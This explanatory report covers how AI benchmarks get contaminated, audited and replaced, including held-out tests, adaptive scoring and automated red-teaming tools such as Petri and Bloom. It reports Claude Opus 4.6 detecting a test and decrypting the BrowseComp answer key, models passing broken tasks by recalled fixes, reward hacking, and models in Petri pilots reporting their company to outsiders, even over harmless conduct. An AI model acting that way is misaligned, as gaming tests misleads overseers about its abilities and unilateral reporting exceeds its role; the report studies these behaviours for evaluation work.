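If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known use of this idea is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned to match the popular GSM8k benchmark (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

Human annotators wrote all the problems without help from language models. They looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

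The comparison works only if GSM8k and GSM1k are equally hard. When annotators tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and scores fell for almost every size of model in the Phi and Mistral families. The frontier models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

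A model that does equally well on both sets may still have trained on the old one. Zhang and colleagues think frontier models may have trained on GSM8k but learned arithmetic well enough not to depend on it. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and they doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone.

Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues show a more serious weakness in look-alike tests, which compare scores on questions that may have leaked with scores on questions that cannot have. On MuSR, training on half the questions raised scores equally on both halves, so there would be no gap to measure. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates of half the questions raised scores on the other half by 7 points, a gain that comparing the two halves would not reveal.

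Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which makes a large memorisation effect unlikely. With 100 questions and a score near 90%, the standard error is about three points, so this check could miss a small effect.

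### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the same February 2026 publication, OpenAI examined whether the tasks were sound. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the remaining failures could have been due to either limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

For each task, the model receives the bug report and the code, but not the tests used to grade its fix. Some of those tests fail until the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after, to confirm that the fix broke nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. For the new audit, it picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

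They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, so any fix that used another name failed. In about 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had various problems.

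If a model solved every sound task and failed every flawed one, its score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%.

The best score was 80.9%, which left only about three points of legitimate improvement below the rough ceiling of 84%. The ceiling is rough because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which may also have flaws, and because a model can pass a flawed task by guessing or recalling what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

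Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks were outside the flawed group, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones. Anthropic had looked for memorisation by comparing the fixes its models wrote with the originals. It removed the suspicious tasks, which made up 8–15% of each SWE-bench version it checked, and the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but it does not explain how the model passed so many flawed tasks. The check would also miss a model that remembers how a fix works and writes it in its own way.

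### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found less contamination and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation and explained why in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

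An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and marked 249 as broken. In one broken task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

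| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that reviewers marked as flawed | about 82 | 249 |
| Share not marked as flawed | 84% | 66% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The best model on Pro scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks, more than the 482 that the engineers had not marked as broken. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they had marked as broken, and more if it failed any of the others. With the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

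Loose tests explain part of this. If a task asks for a feature that handles three kinds of input but the tests try only one, a model that handles only that kind passes with an incomplete solution. Such a task is broken, but it raises scores instead of lowering them. The engineers chose loose tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. If the best model passed all of these and every sound task, that would account for 551 of its 587 passes. The other 36 must come from tasks with different flaws, where the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the fix or looked it up. The engineers may also have been too harsh on some tasks.

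The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The highest achievable score would then be between 76% and 85%, and the best score falls within that range. As expected, the count of unsolvable tasks is lower than the count of broken ones, since a task with loose tests is broken but still solvable.

Leaks and flaws can also distort the ranking of models, because they don't affect every model equally. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, moving it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

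NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to pay more attention to loopholes in tasks, because models are getting better at solving problems and may have learned in training to exploit loopholes.

### A model that obtained the answer key

Claude Opus 4.6 reached some BrowseComp answers by recognising that it was taking a test, working out which one, and decrypting the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. Ordinary searches for leaks would miss this. Encrypting answers can keep readable copies out of training data, but a model that can decrypt the answers can still read them.

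Anthropic reported in a March update to the model's *System Card* (2026) that an improved detector had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a test where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of the 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost a whole point. A model that obtains an answer improperly may also be able to find it properly, so the number of leaked answers can overstate how much the leaks raised the score.

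Anthropic's earlier detector had missed all 11, and the company had published the original score in February on the strength of that check.

### What a clean check establishes

How much a clean result proves depends on how many leaks the check would catch. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 randomly chosen questions and finds no leak. If a share q of all the questions leaked and the check catches each leak with probability s, the chance of finding nothing is

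(1 − qs)¹⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% gives q ≈ 0.03/s, the largest share of leaked questions still reasonably consistent with the result. For a perfect check, the limit would be about 3%. Wang and colleagues' detector for explicit answers found during web search caught 83.3% of these answers when measured against human judgements on one dataset. With a detector that good, a clean result would limit the leaked share to about 3.5%. The best text filter for CodeForces caught 6.5% of paraphrases, which would put the limit at about 45%, assuming one paraphrase per leaked question. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that a standard overlap search found nothing when almost half of the questions had paraphrases in the training data.

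Questions can be faulty even when a check finds no leaked answers. SWE-bench Pro did fairly well on OpenAI's memory probe, but about 30% of its tasks later turned out to be broken. For a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, overly strict marking is usually a greater concern than lenient marking, because it hides ability. Evaluators should therefore start with the questions the model failed, but they also need to review some it passed to find tests that are too loose.

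A clean result applies only to the model and test conditions the evaluator checked. Despite Anthropic's efforts to prevent it, some BrowseComp answers leaked online and probably ended up in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. People keep posting questions and answers after a check, so evaluators have to repeat it for each new model.

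## Building tests the model has not seen

The makers of a held-out test keep its tasks away from developers and out of training data until the test is used, which avoids much of this repeated checking. Evaluators can pay experts to write such tasks in private, collect questions newer than the model, generate questions with a program, or set problems with no published answer.

### Private questions written by experts

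FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is mostly private. The version released in June 2026 has 338 problems with known solutions, according to systems-analysis.ru. Only 12 are public, and the main scores come from the rest.

A private set makes models easy to compare because the evaluator can give them all the same questions, even a year apart. The main drawback is the time experts spend writing the questions. It took 49 mathematicians to produce 100 questions for Benchmarks in Leipzig, a research-level mathematics set, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study that tests models on open conjectures.

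An expert writing a private test question can unknowingly rewrite a textbook exercise, and the model may have trained on that textbook. Private questions can also leak each time someone uses them, because evaluators usually have to send them to computers that the developer controls.

### Questions newer than the model

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems that came out after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions and draws on recent material such as competitions and news articles. OpenAI ran a similar, small-scale follow-up to ExploitBench using 20 software flaws disclosed more recently.

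Material published after a model's training cutoff costs little to obtain, and evaluators spend mainly on turning it into questions and checking the answers. But new contest problems often reuse old ideas, and a model with web access can look up an answer posted the day before. Filtering by date also depends on developers accurately reporting the cutoff.

Fair comparisons use up questions quickly. Suppose a test gains 40 questions a month, and one model's training data ends in March while another's ends in September. At the end of November, only the 80 questions from October and November are new to both. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is

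√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 5.6 percentage points,

so the test would miss a small difference between the models. An older model's published score came from other questions, which may have been easier. The evaluator has to run that model again or link the two versions of the test statistically.

### Questions from a program

A program can fill in a question template with new names and numbers and calculate the right answer each time. In a hacking test, it could set up a small network with random passwords and a randomly chosen flaw. Once a programmer has written the program, each new task takes almost no effort to make. Evaluators can wait until two models have finished training, then generate a fresh set of tasks and give it to both.

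The template can still leak. Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment suggests that practice on some tasks from a generator would probably raise a model's scores on new tasks from the same generator. The number of tasks can also be misleading. If a model can do either all or none of the tasks from a given template, 1,000 tasks from ten templates provide little more evidence than ten tasks.

A language model can write more varied questions. arXivMath used one to turn the abstracts of mathematics papers into questions, and rejected abstracts that didn't yield a self-contained problem. This is much cheaper than paying mathematicians to write the questions. But the source papers are public, so a model tested with web search may find the results there.

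### Problems with no published answer

Epoch AI has a second collection of problems, all of them unsolved. One is to find a curve with certain rare arithmetic properties. No one knows an example, but a computer program can check whether a proposed curve qualifies. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* calls such a program a verifier, and each problem needs its own. The main cost is paying mathematicians, because both the problems and the verifiers take a lot of work.

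Each model gets four attempts at each problem, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). It can search the web, run Python and use a command line, and it can write up to a million tokens per attempt. When a verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician confirms it before it counts towards the headline result. Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers by importance, with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians.

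Solving a previously unsolved problem is strong evidence of a model's ability, because there was no answer to copy. Failure is much weaker evidence of a limit, since every human who tried has failed too. Comparing models is also difficult, because once one model's solution becomes public, a later model may repeat it. Evaluators can avoid this by testing several models at the same time, but they can't fairly add another model later.

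People tend to hear about the problems that AI solved and not the ones it failed to solve, so a list of famous successes can't show how often it succeeds. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* samples conjectures at random from a collection called OpenConjecture, so its results give a success rate for a defined set of problems.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses questions whose answers exist but are not public. For the first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions for a week. The experiment was informal, and organisers can't control how much human help a system gets in an open format like this.

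The second batch was more formal, with the organisers testing and grading four systems themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). These were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call publicly available models) built by academic teams. Creating, testing and grading the batch took from March to June. It again had ten problems, so the standard error for a system that solves half of them is about 16 percentage points. Because the organisers knew the answers, they could be sure that every problem was solvable, which makes a failure more informative than one on an open problem.

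### How a held-out test wears out

Even if no question leaks, a held-out test becomes less reliable as developers use it. Developers learn something about the questions from each score, and when they use scores to choose between model versions, they fit their choice to that particular test.

Picking a model version by its test score can hide ability in a safety test. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, each of which would answer half of a large pool of questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions from the pool, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so by chance alone the best version will score about 56% and the worst about 44%. A developer that wants a high mathematics score will choose the best version, but one that wants to show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge will choose the worst and report 44%, although the true figure is 50%.

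Evaluators can calculate how much error to allow for. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its true value. If a developer fixes k versions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε on n randomly chosen questions is at most

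2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of their true values, including the one that the developer picks. For δ = 5%, the bound is:

| Versions fixed in advance (k) | Error bound, 500 questions | Error bound, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.9 points |
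| 100 | 9.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 5.1 points |

The bound grows slowly because k appears inside a logarithm. Testing 1,000 versions instead of one raises it by only 70%. To bring it back to 6.1 points, the evaluator would need about 1,440 questions instead of 500.

### When each version depends on earlier scores

In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next. Each new version therefore depends on the questions through the earlier scores, so the formula no longer applies.

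Blum and Hardt show how much this can inflate scores on a test of yes-or-no questions. An attacker submits random answers many times and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. On average, these agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and combining them by majority vote adds up their small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 submissions and 500 questions, the combined answers would score about 78%, but they would get only 50% on new questions. That gap is about 28 points, whereas the bound for 1,000 versions fixed in advance was 10.3 points.

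An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who tries to predict random labels from 10,000 random variables. Using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, she looks for variables that correlate with the labels in both sets. She combines the 500 strongest into a predictor and tests it on the same held-out examples. It appears to be more than 63% accurate, though no predictor can do better than 50% on new data.

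The damage is often much smaller in real use. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and found little overfitting. They suggest that people learn little about individual questions if they use the hidden test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best. An evaluator can't count on developers to limit themselves to this when they have a strong reason to get below a threshold.

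### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, which reveals very little about the hidden questions. The developer can freely use a practice set from the same source. For each version of the model, the mechanism compares the practice score with the hidden score. If they are close, it reports the practice score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they are far apart, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops reporting scores.

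Suppose the threshold is four points. If a version scores 62% on the practice set and 60% on the hidden set, the mechanism reports 62%. If the next version scores 70% and 61%, the mechanism reports about 61% and the budget falls by one. The mechanism also adds noise to the threshold so that developers can't work out the hidden score from near misses. In the experiment with random labels, it stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out examples.

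The number of versions a reusable holdout can check grows exponentially with the number of hidden questions, as long as few of them overfit to the practice set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfit versions it can handle grows only with the square of the number of questions. In practice, the constants in the proof matter more than these growth rates. Suppose an evaluator wants to check 100 versions, with a budget of ten that overfit, and be 95% confident that every answer is within ten percentage points. The theorem guarantees this only with about 14 million questions, while writing a new test for every version would take about 415 questions each, or 41,500 in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise.

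The Ladder is simpler. It stores a participant's best score so far and reports a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin; otherwise, it repeats the old one. With a margin of five points, the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions the participant submits. The Ladder's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack grows with the square root. But with 100 submissions and a five-point margin, the proven bound on its error is about 15 points on a test of 10,000 questions and a useless 50 or so points on a test of 500.

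The Ladder also fails if a participant can open more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best version so far. In a dangerous-capability test, where developers want low scores, the evaluator would have to reverse the Ladder and report only new lows. The version that a company wants to release might then never get its own score.

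For a test with a few hundred questions, a counting argument that Dwork and colleagues also use gives a more useful bound. If the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", there are at most two possible second versions of the model, four possible third versions, and so on. Over ten rounds, there are at most 1,023 versions that the developer could test. The formula for versions fixed in advance then applies with k = 1,023, which gives a bound of 10.3 points on 500 questions. If the evaluator reports exact scores instead, each round has 501 possible results, and the same argument gives a bound of about 24 points. An evaluator can therefore keep a test useful for longer by reporting less and allowing fewer rounds.

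### Who holds the test

These limits work only if the developer can't see the questions. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API, the interface that outside software uses to send it requests, sends every question to the developer's servers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API for ten business days before its release. In a test like this, the evaluator can keep the answer key and mark the responses elsewhere, but a strong model's responses may contain most of the correct answers.

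A developer can promise in a contract not to store or read the questions, but outsiders may find it hard to check whether it keeps that promise. The evaluator could run the model on its own computers, though the developer would then have to trust the evaluator not to let anyone steal the model. They could also use a sealed machine on which neither side can read the other's files. If the evaluator has none of these options, it should treat every question it sends as exposed and save some unused questions for the final version of the model.

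Whether a developer wants a high or low score depends on what the test measures. A company that has seen the questions in a mathematics test could train its model on them to raise the score. A company that has seen the questions in a weapons test could remove only the knowledge needed to answer them and leave related knowledge in place. The low score would accurately reflect the model's performance on those questions, but not what it knows about the rest of the subject.

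Developers can get access to a test's questions by funding it. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the original FrontierMath, owns them and has access to them, according to an Epoch AI statement quoted on Lightnews. Other companies' models did not have this possible advantage. Outsiders comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the questions, though access alone doesn't show that it did. A test maker can reduce this problem by withholding the solutions to some questions from the funder and checking whether the funder's model does worse on them.

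*FrontierMath* says that Epoch AI is the sole owner of Open Problems and that a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot version. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to anyone, but only OpenAI has bought it so far. A correct solution to an unsolved problem is equally impressive whoever paid for the verifier. But a buyer can check many more attempts than the four that Epoch AI normally gives a model, so companies can't be fairly compared by how many problems they have solved.

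Unpaid evaluators can still depend on a developer. METR did not charge for its work on Mythos 5.1, but it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can see how much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

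### The cost of long tasks

Human baselines make long tasks especially expensive. If an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and wants two people to complete each one, it needs

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

of expert work. At $300 an hour, that is $960,000, before the cost of writing the tasks or paying people who give up. METR spent several researcher-years on the human times for its existing tasks and still had to rely on estimates for most of the longest ones.

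Money doesn't remove the delay, either. METR and Epoch AI worked together on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which models rebuild existing software. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. Models seem to have partly saturated the set while it was still in development.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in early 2026 that models would have time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year, and that METR might struggle to create similar software tasks hard enough to measure them. After testing Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR concluded that it would need to develop additional hard tasks to bound the model's capabilities by testing alone. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

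### Tests designed by AI

If models could design good evaluations, new tests might keep up with new models. The model-written designs in METR's November 2026 update were not yet useful to its staff, but such designs are improving fast. According to Newsroom America, METR rated designs by models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar".

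A test written by a model would need independent checking, even if it were well designed. The model may leave out tasks that it can't come up with or can't grade correctly, and a later model from the same developer may have the same weaknesses. If the model writing the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also see the test before anyone uses it.

Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, so a model that does it well is closer to having a capability that evaluators are trying to rule out.

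## Adapting the test to the model's answers

An adaptive test uses a model's earlier answers to decide what to ask it next. Evaluators use adaptive tests for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to estimate a model's ability with few questions, by picking the questions in a bank that suit its level. The other is to find out whether the model can or will do something dangerous, by repeatedly changing the task or situation in search of an example.

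### Choosing the most informative question

In the two-parameter form of item response theory, which puts ability and difficulty on one scale, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability θ at which a model has a one-half chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as θ passes b.

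*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In calibration, evaluators collect many models' answers to the whole bank and fit a and b for every question. In adaptive testing, they keep those values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from a few answers.

How much an answer adds to the precision of that estimate depends on the question's Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P).

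P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of passing a question and 0.0475 when it has a 95% chance. If both questions have the same discrimination, a, the first therefore provides about five times as much information. Testers learn little from asking a strong model an easy question, because they could have guessed the result. Discrimination has an even larger effect, since doubling a quadruples the information.

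Information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a bank has plenty of questions at every half-step of difficulty, all with a = 2. The evaluator starts by assuming that the new model comes from a population with an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She always picks a question whose difficulty is closest to her current ability estimate, and she stops when the standard error falls below 0.5.

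| Question | Difficulty (b) | Predicted chance of passing | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 51% | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 45% | Wrong | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 57% | Right | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The evaluator can stop after four questions, but nearly a quarter of the information still comes from her starting assumption. To reach a standard error of 0.2, she would need at least 24 questions, or about 126 if she used only questions that the model passes 95% of the time.

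Weak and strong models both get about half of their questions right in such a test, so the result is the ability estimate rather than the percentage of correct answers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that questions chosen adaptively may no longer represent the full benchmark. A test of biology and chemistry could end up with almost no chemistry questions if those questions do a poor job of distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

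### How well it works on language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six common benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on 102 models from a public leaderboard, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check whether a score reflected more than performance on a single benchmark, they used it to predict each model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability.

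With ten randomly chosen questions and ordinary percentage scores, the predictions were off by an average of 20 places. Scoring ten random questions with item response theory reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the gap was much smaller, with an error of 9.1 places for the ordinary method and 8.3 for the adaptive one. Adaptive choice helped more with noise, as scores from ten adaptively chosen questions fluctuated about as much from one point in training to the next as scores from 500 random ones.

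The method also avoids many faulty questions. Random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to pass a mislabeled question, so its discrimination is low and the method rarely picks it.

These were fairly small models that had not finished training. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the method on six safety benchmarks. One was the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. They calibrated the method on 19 models and held out ten. With 78 adaptively chosen questions, 94% fewer than the full set, the ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the full benchmark.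 With 78 random questions, the correlation was 0.86. Most of the reduction was possible because roughly ranking ten models takes far fewer than 1,273 questions.

On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 questions, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. It reached a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached 0.90 after about 556. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety, which a single ability score may describe poorly. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that a model can be robust to one kind of harmful request and vulnerable to another.

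Calibration is a weak point whatever the subject. Fitting two values for each question from 19 models' answers leaves a lot of room for error. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of how small samples of models and large question banks affect such estimates, and gives them as a reason to check the fitted difficulties. The values also describe how hard the questions were for the models in the sample. A new model trained heavily on biology papers might pass questions that were hard for every earlier model and fail some that were easy for them.

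Adaptive testing also affects how well a private question bank stays secret. A developer that sees only 78 of the bank's questions learns less about it than one that sees all 1,273. But in Hofmann and colleagues' method, every model gets the same first question, and the few highly discriminating questions, whose leak would most damage the test, will come up repeatedly.

### Above the hardest question

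No question bank can accurately measure ability far above the difficulty of its hardest questions. Suppose those questions have difficulty b = 3 and discrimination a = 2. A model with an ability of 5 answers about 98% of them correctly, and one with an ability of 6 answers about 99.8% correctly. On ten such questions, the weaker model gets a perfect score 83% of the time and the stronger one 98% of the time, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them.

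If the model passes every item, the formula gives no best estimate of θ, because each higher value fits the answers slightly better than the last. The evaluator's starting assumption about θ keeps the estimate finite, but it also determines the upper limit. She can still report a lower limit.

Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem just below the top of the bank. The fit gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no model in the calibration sample answered correctly. A model better than any in the sample will quickly reach these questions, and the method can't tell which of them are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. That works well for a model that is catching up with others, but for the most capable model in the world, no equally capable models exist to calibrate on. Human completion times could be a rough substitute,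 although they don't always match what is difficult for an AI.

An adaptive test can support a rule-out when its question bank extends well past the capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is an ability of 2. The model in the example had an estimated ability of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.48, so a 95% interval reaches about 1.8, just below the threshold. This would be a real upper bound because the bank had questions at 2 and above that the model was likely to fail. Hard biology tasks that still separate the newest models, such as those Ellison and colleagues identified, would suit this kind of bank. The bound covers only chance variation in the answers, so the evaluator still has to justify placing the threshold at 2 and show that the model was performing at its best.

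### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Red-teaming experts also adapt to a model's answers. They give it a task, see how it responds, and change the task or the setting before trying again. They don't need a calibrated question bank because they are trying to find one serious failure, no matter how many harmless answers they get first.

Three AI models can carry out the same loop. A tester model, usually called the auditor, sets up a situation and reacts to what happens. The target is the model under test. A judge reads the finished conversation and scores it.

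Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes in plain language what to investigate, for example whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. The auditor makes a plan, plays the part of the user, and invents the results of any tools the target tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently from there. The judge then scores each transcript on several scales, such as deception, so people can read the most worrying ones first.

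In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models playing the role of a company's assistant tried to report the company to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one feature of the situation at a time to learn what affected this behaviour. The models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water in the ocean.

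Anthropic called its summary scores very provisional and said that 111 scenarios were too few to cover many unusual cases. It also argued that an individual case of bad behaviour is informative whatever the summary score. That is right, provided somebody checks the transcript. If a company says its model never deceives users, one confirmed case disproves the claim, regardless of how the auditor found it.

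Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

Petri mostly tests for propensities. Searching for a dangerous capability works the same way, but the judge has to establish whether the target completed the task. A language model may not be able to tell whether a long piece of code works, so a program or an expert usually has to check.

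### From exploration to measurement

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour appears. It works in four stages. One model studies a description of the behaviour, then writes many scenarios that might bring it out. Bloom runs each scenario with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

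Unlike Petri, Bloom can't go back and try a conversation again, so its results are easier to compare between models. But it adapts its conversations to the target's replies and usually ends them as soon as the behaviour appears. The elicitation rate therefore measures how often one tester elicits the behaviour with the scenarios it wrote, within a set number of turns.

To test Bloom's accuracy, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering the user. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. These results suggest that Bloom has a low miss rate, but only for behaviors that a model has no reason to hide.

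The result can depend heavily on which model does the testing. One of the planted habits was to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The altered model scored about one point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 was the tester, and about six points higher with other testers. Someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model barely had the habit.

The tester's knowledge can matter as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in their study meant using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible coding task. They kept the auditor and target the same, changed only the background material given to the auditor, and ran about 20 audits for each combination.

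| Material given to the auditor | Effect on the reward-hacking score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| A real software project, to make the scenario more realistic | Fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one auditor–target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another; the other two pairs were near the minimum throughout |
| Records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark | Rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 |

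Giving the auditor the short summary of that benchmark, without any records of the target's behaviour, produced most of the increase. The summary probably gave the auditor a better idea of what to look for. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the same behaviour differently, and they found no consistent effect on two other behaviours.

The scores of 1.7 and 6.1 came from the same target model. A low score from a search may therefore mean only that the tester didn't know where to look. *ANCHOR* (2026) similarly argues that, in tests for misuse, an auditor that refuses to play a malicious user, or plays one badly, makes the target look safer than it is.

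### SSP-Bench

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides the clearest published comparison between a static safety leaderboard and newly generated prompts. In the safety part of the benchmark, which also covers security and privacy, a language model writes harmful requests based on documented AI incidents and existing red-teaming prompts. Three small models answer each batch, and the generator makes the next batch harder or easier depending on their results. From 4,656 candidates, the program selects 1,768 that are difficult, varied, unlike existing test prompts, and useful for telling models apart.

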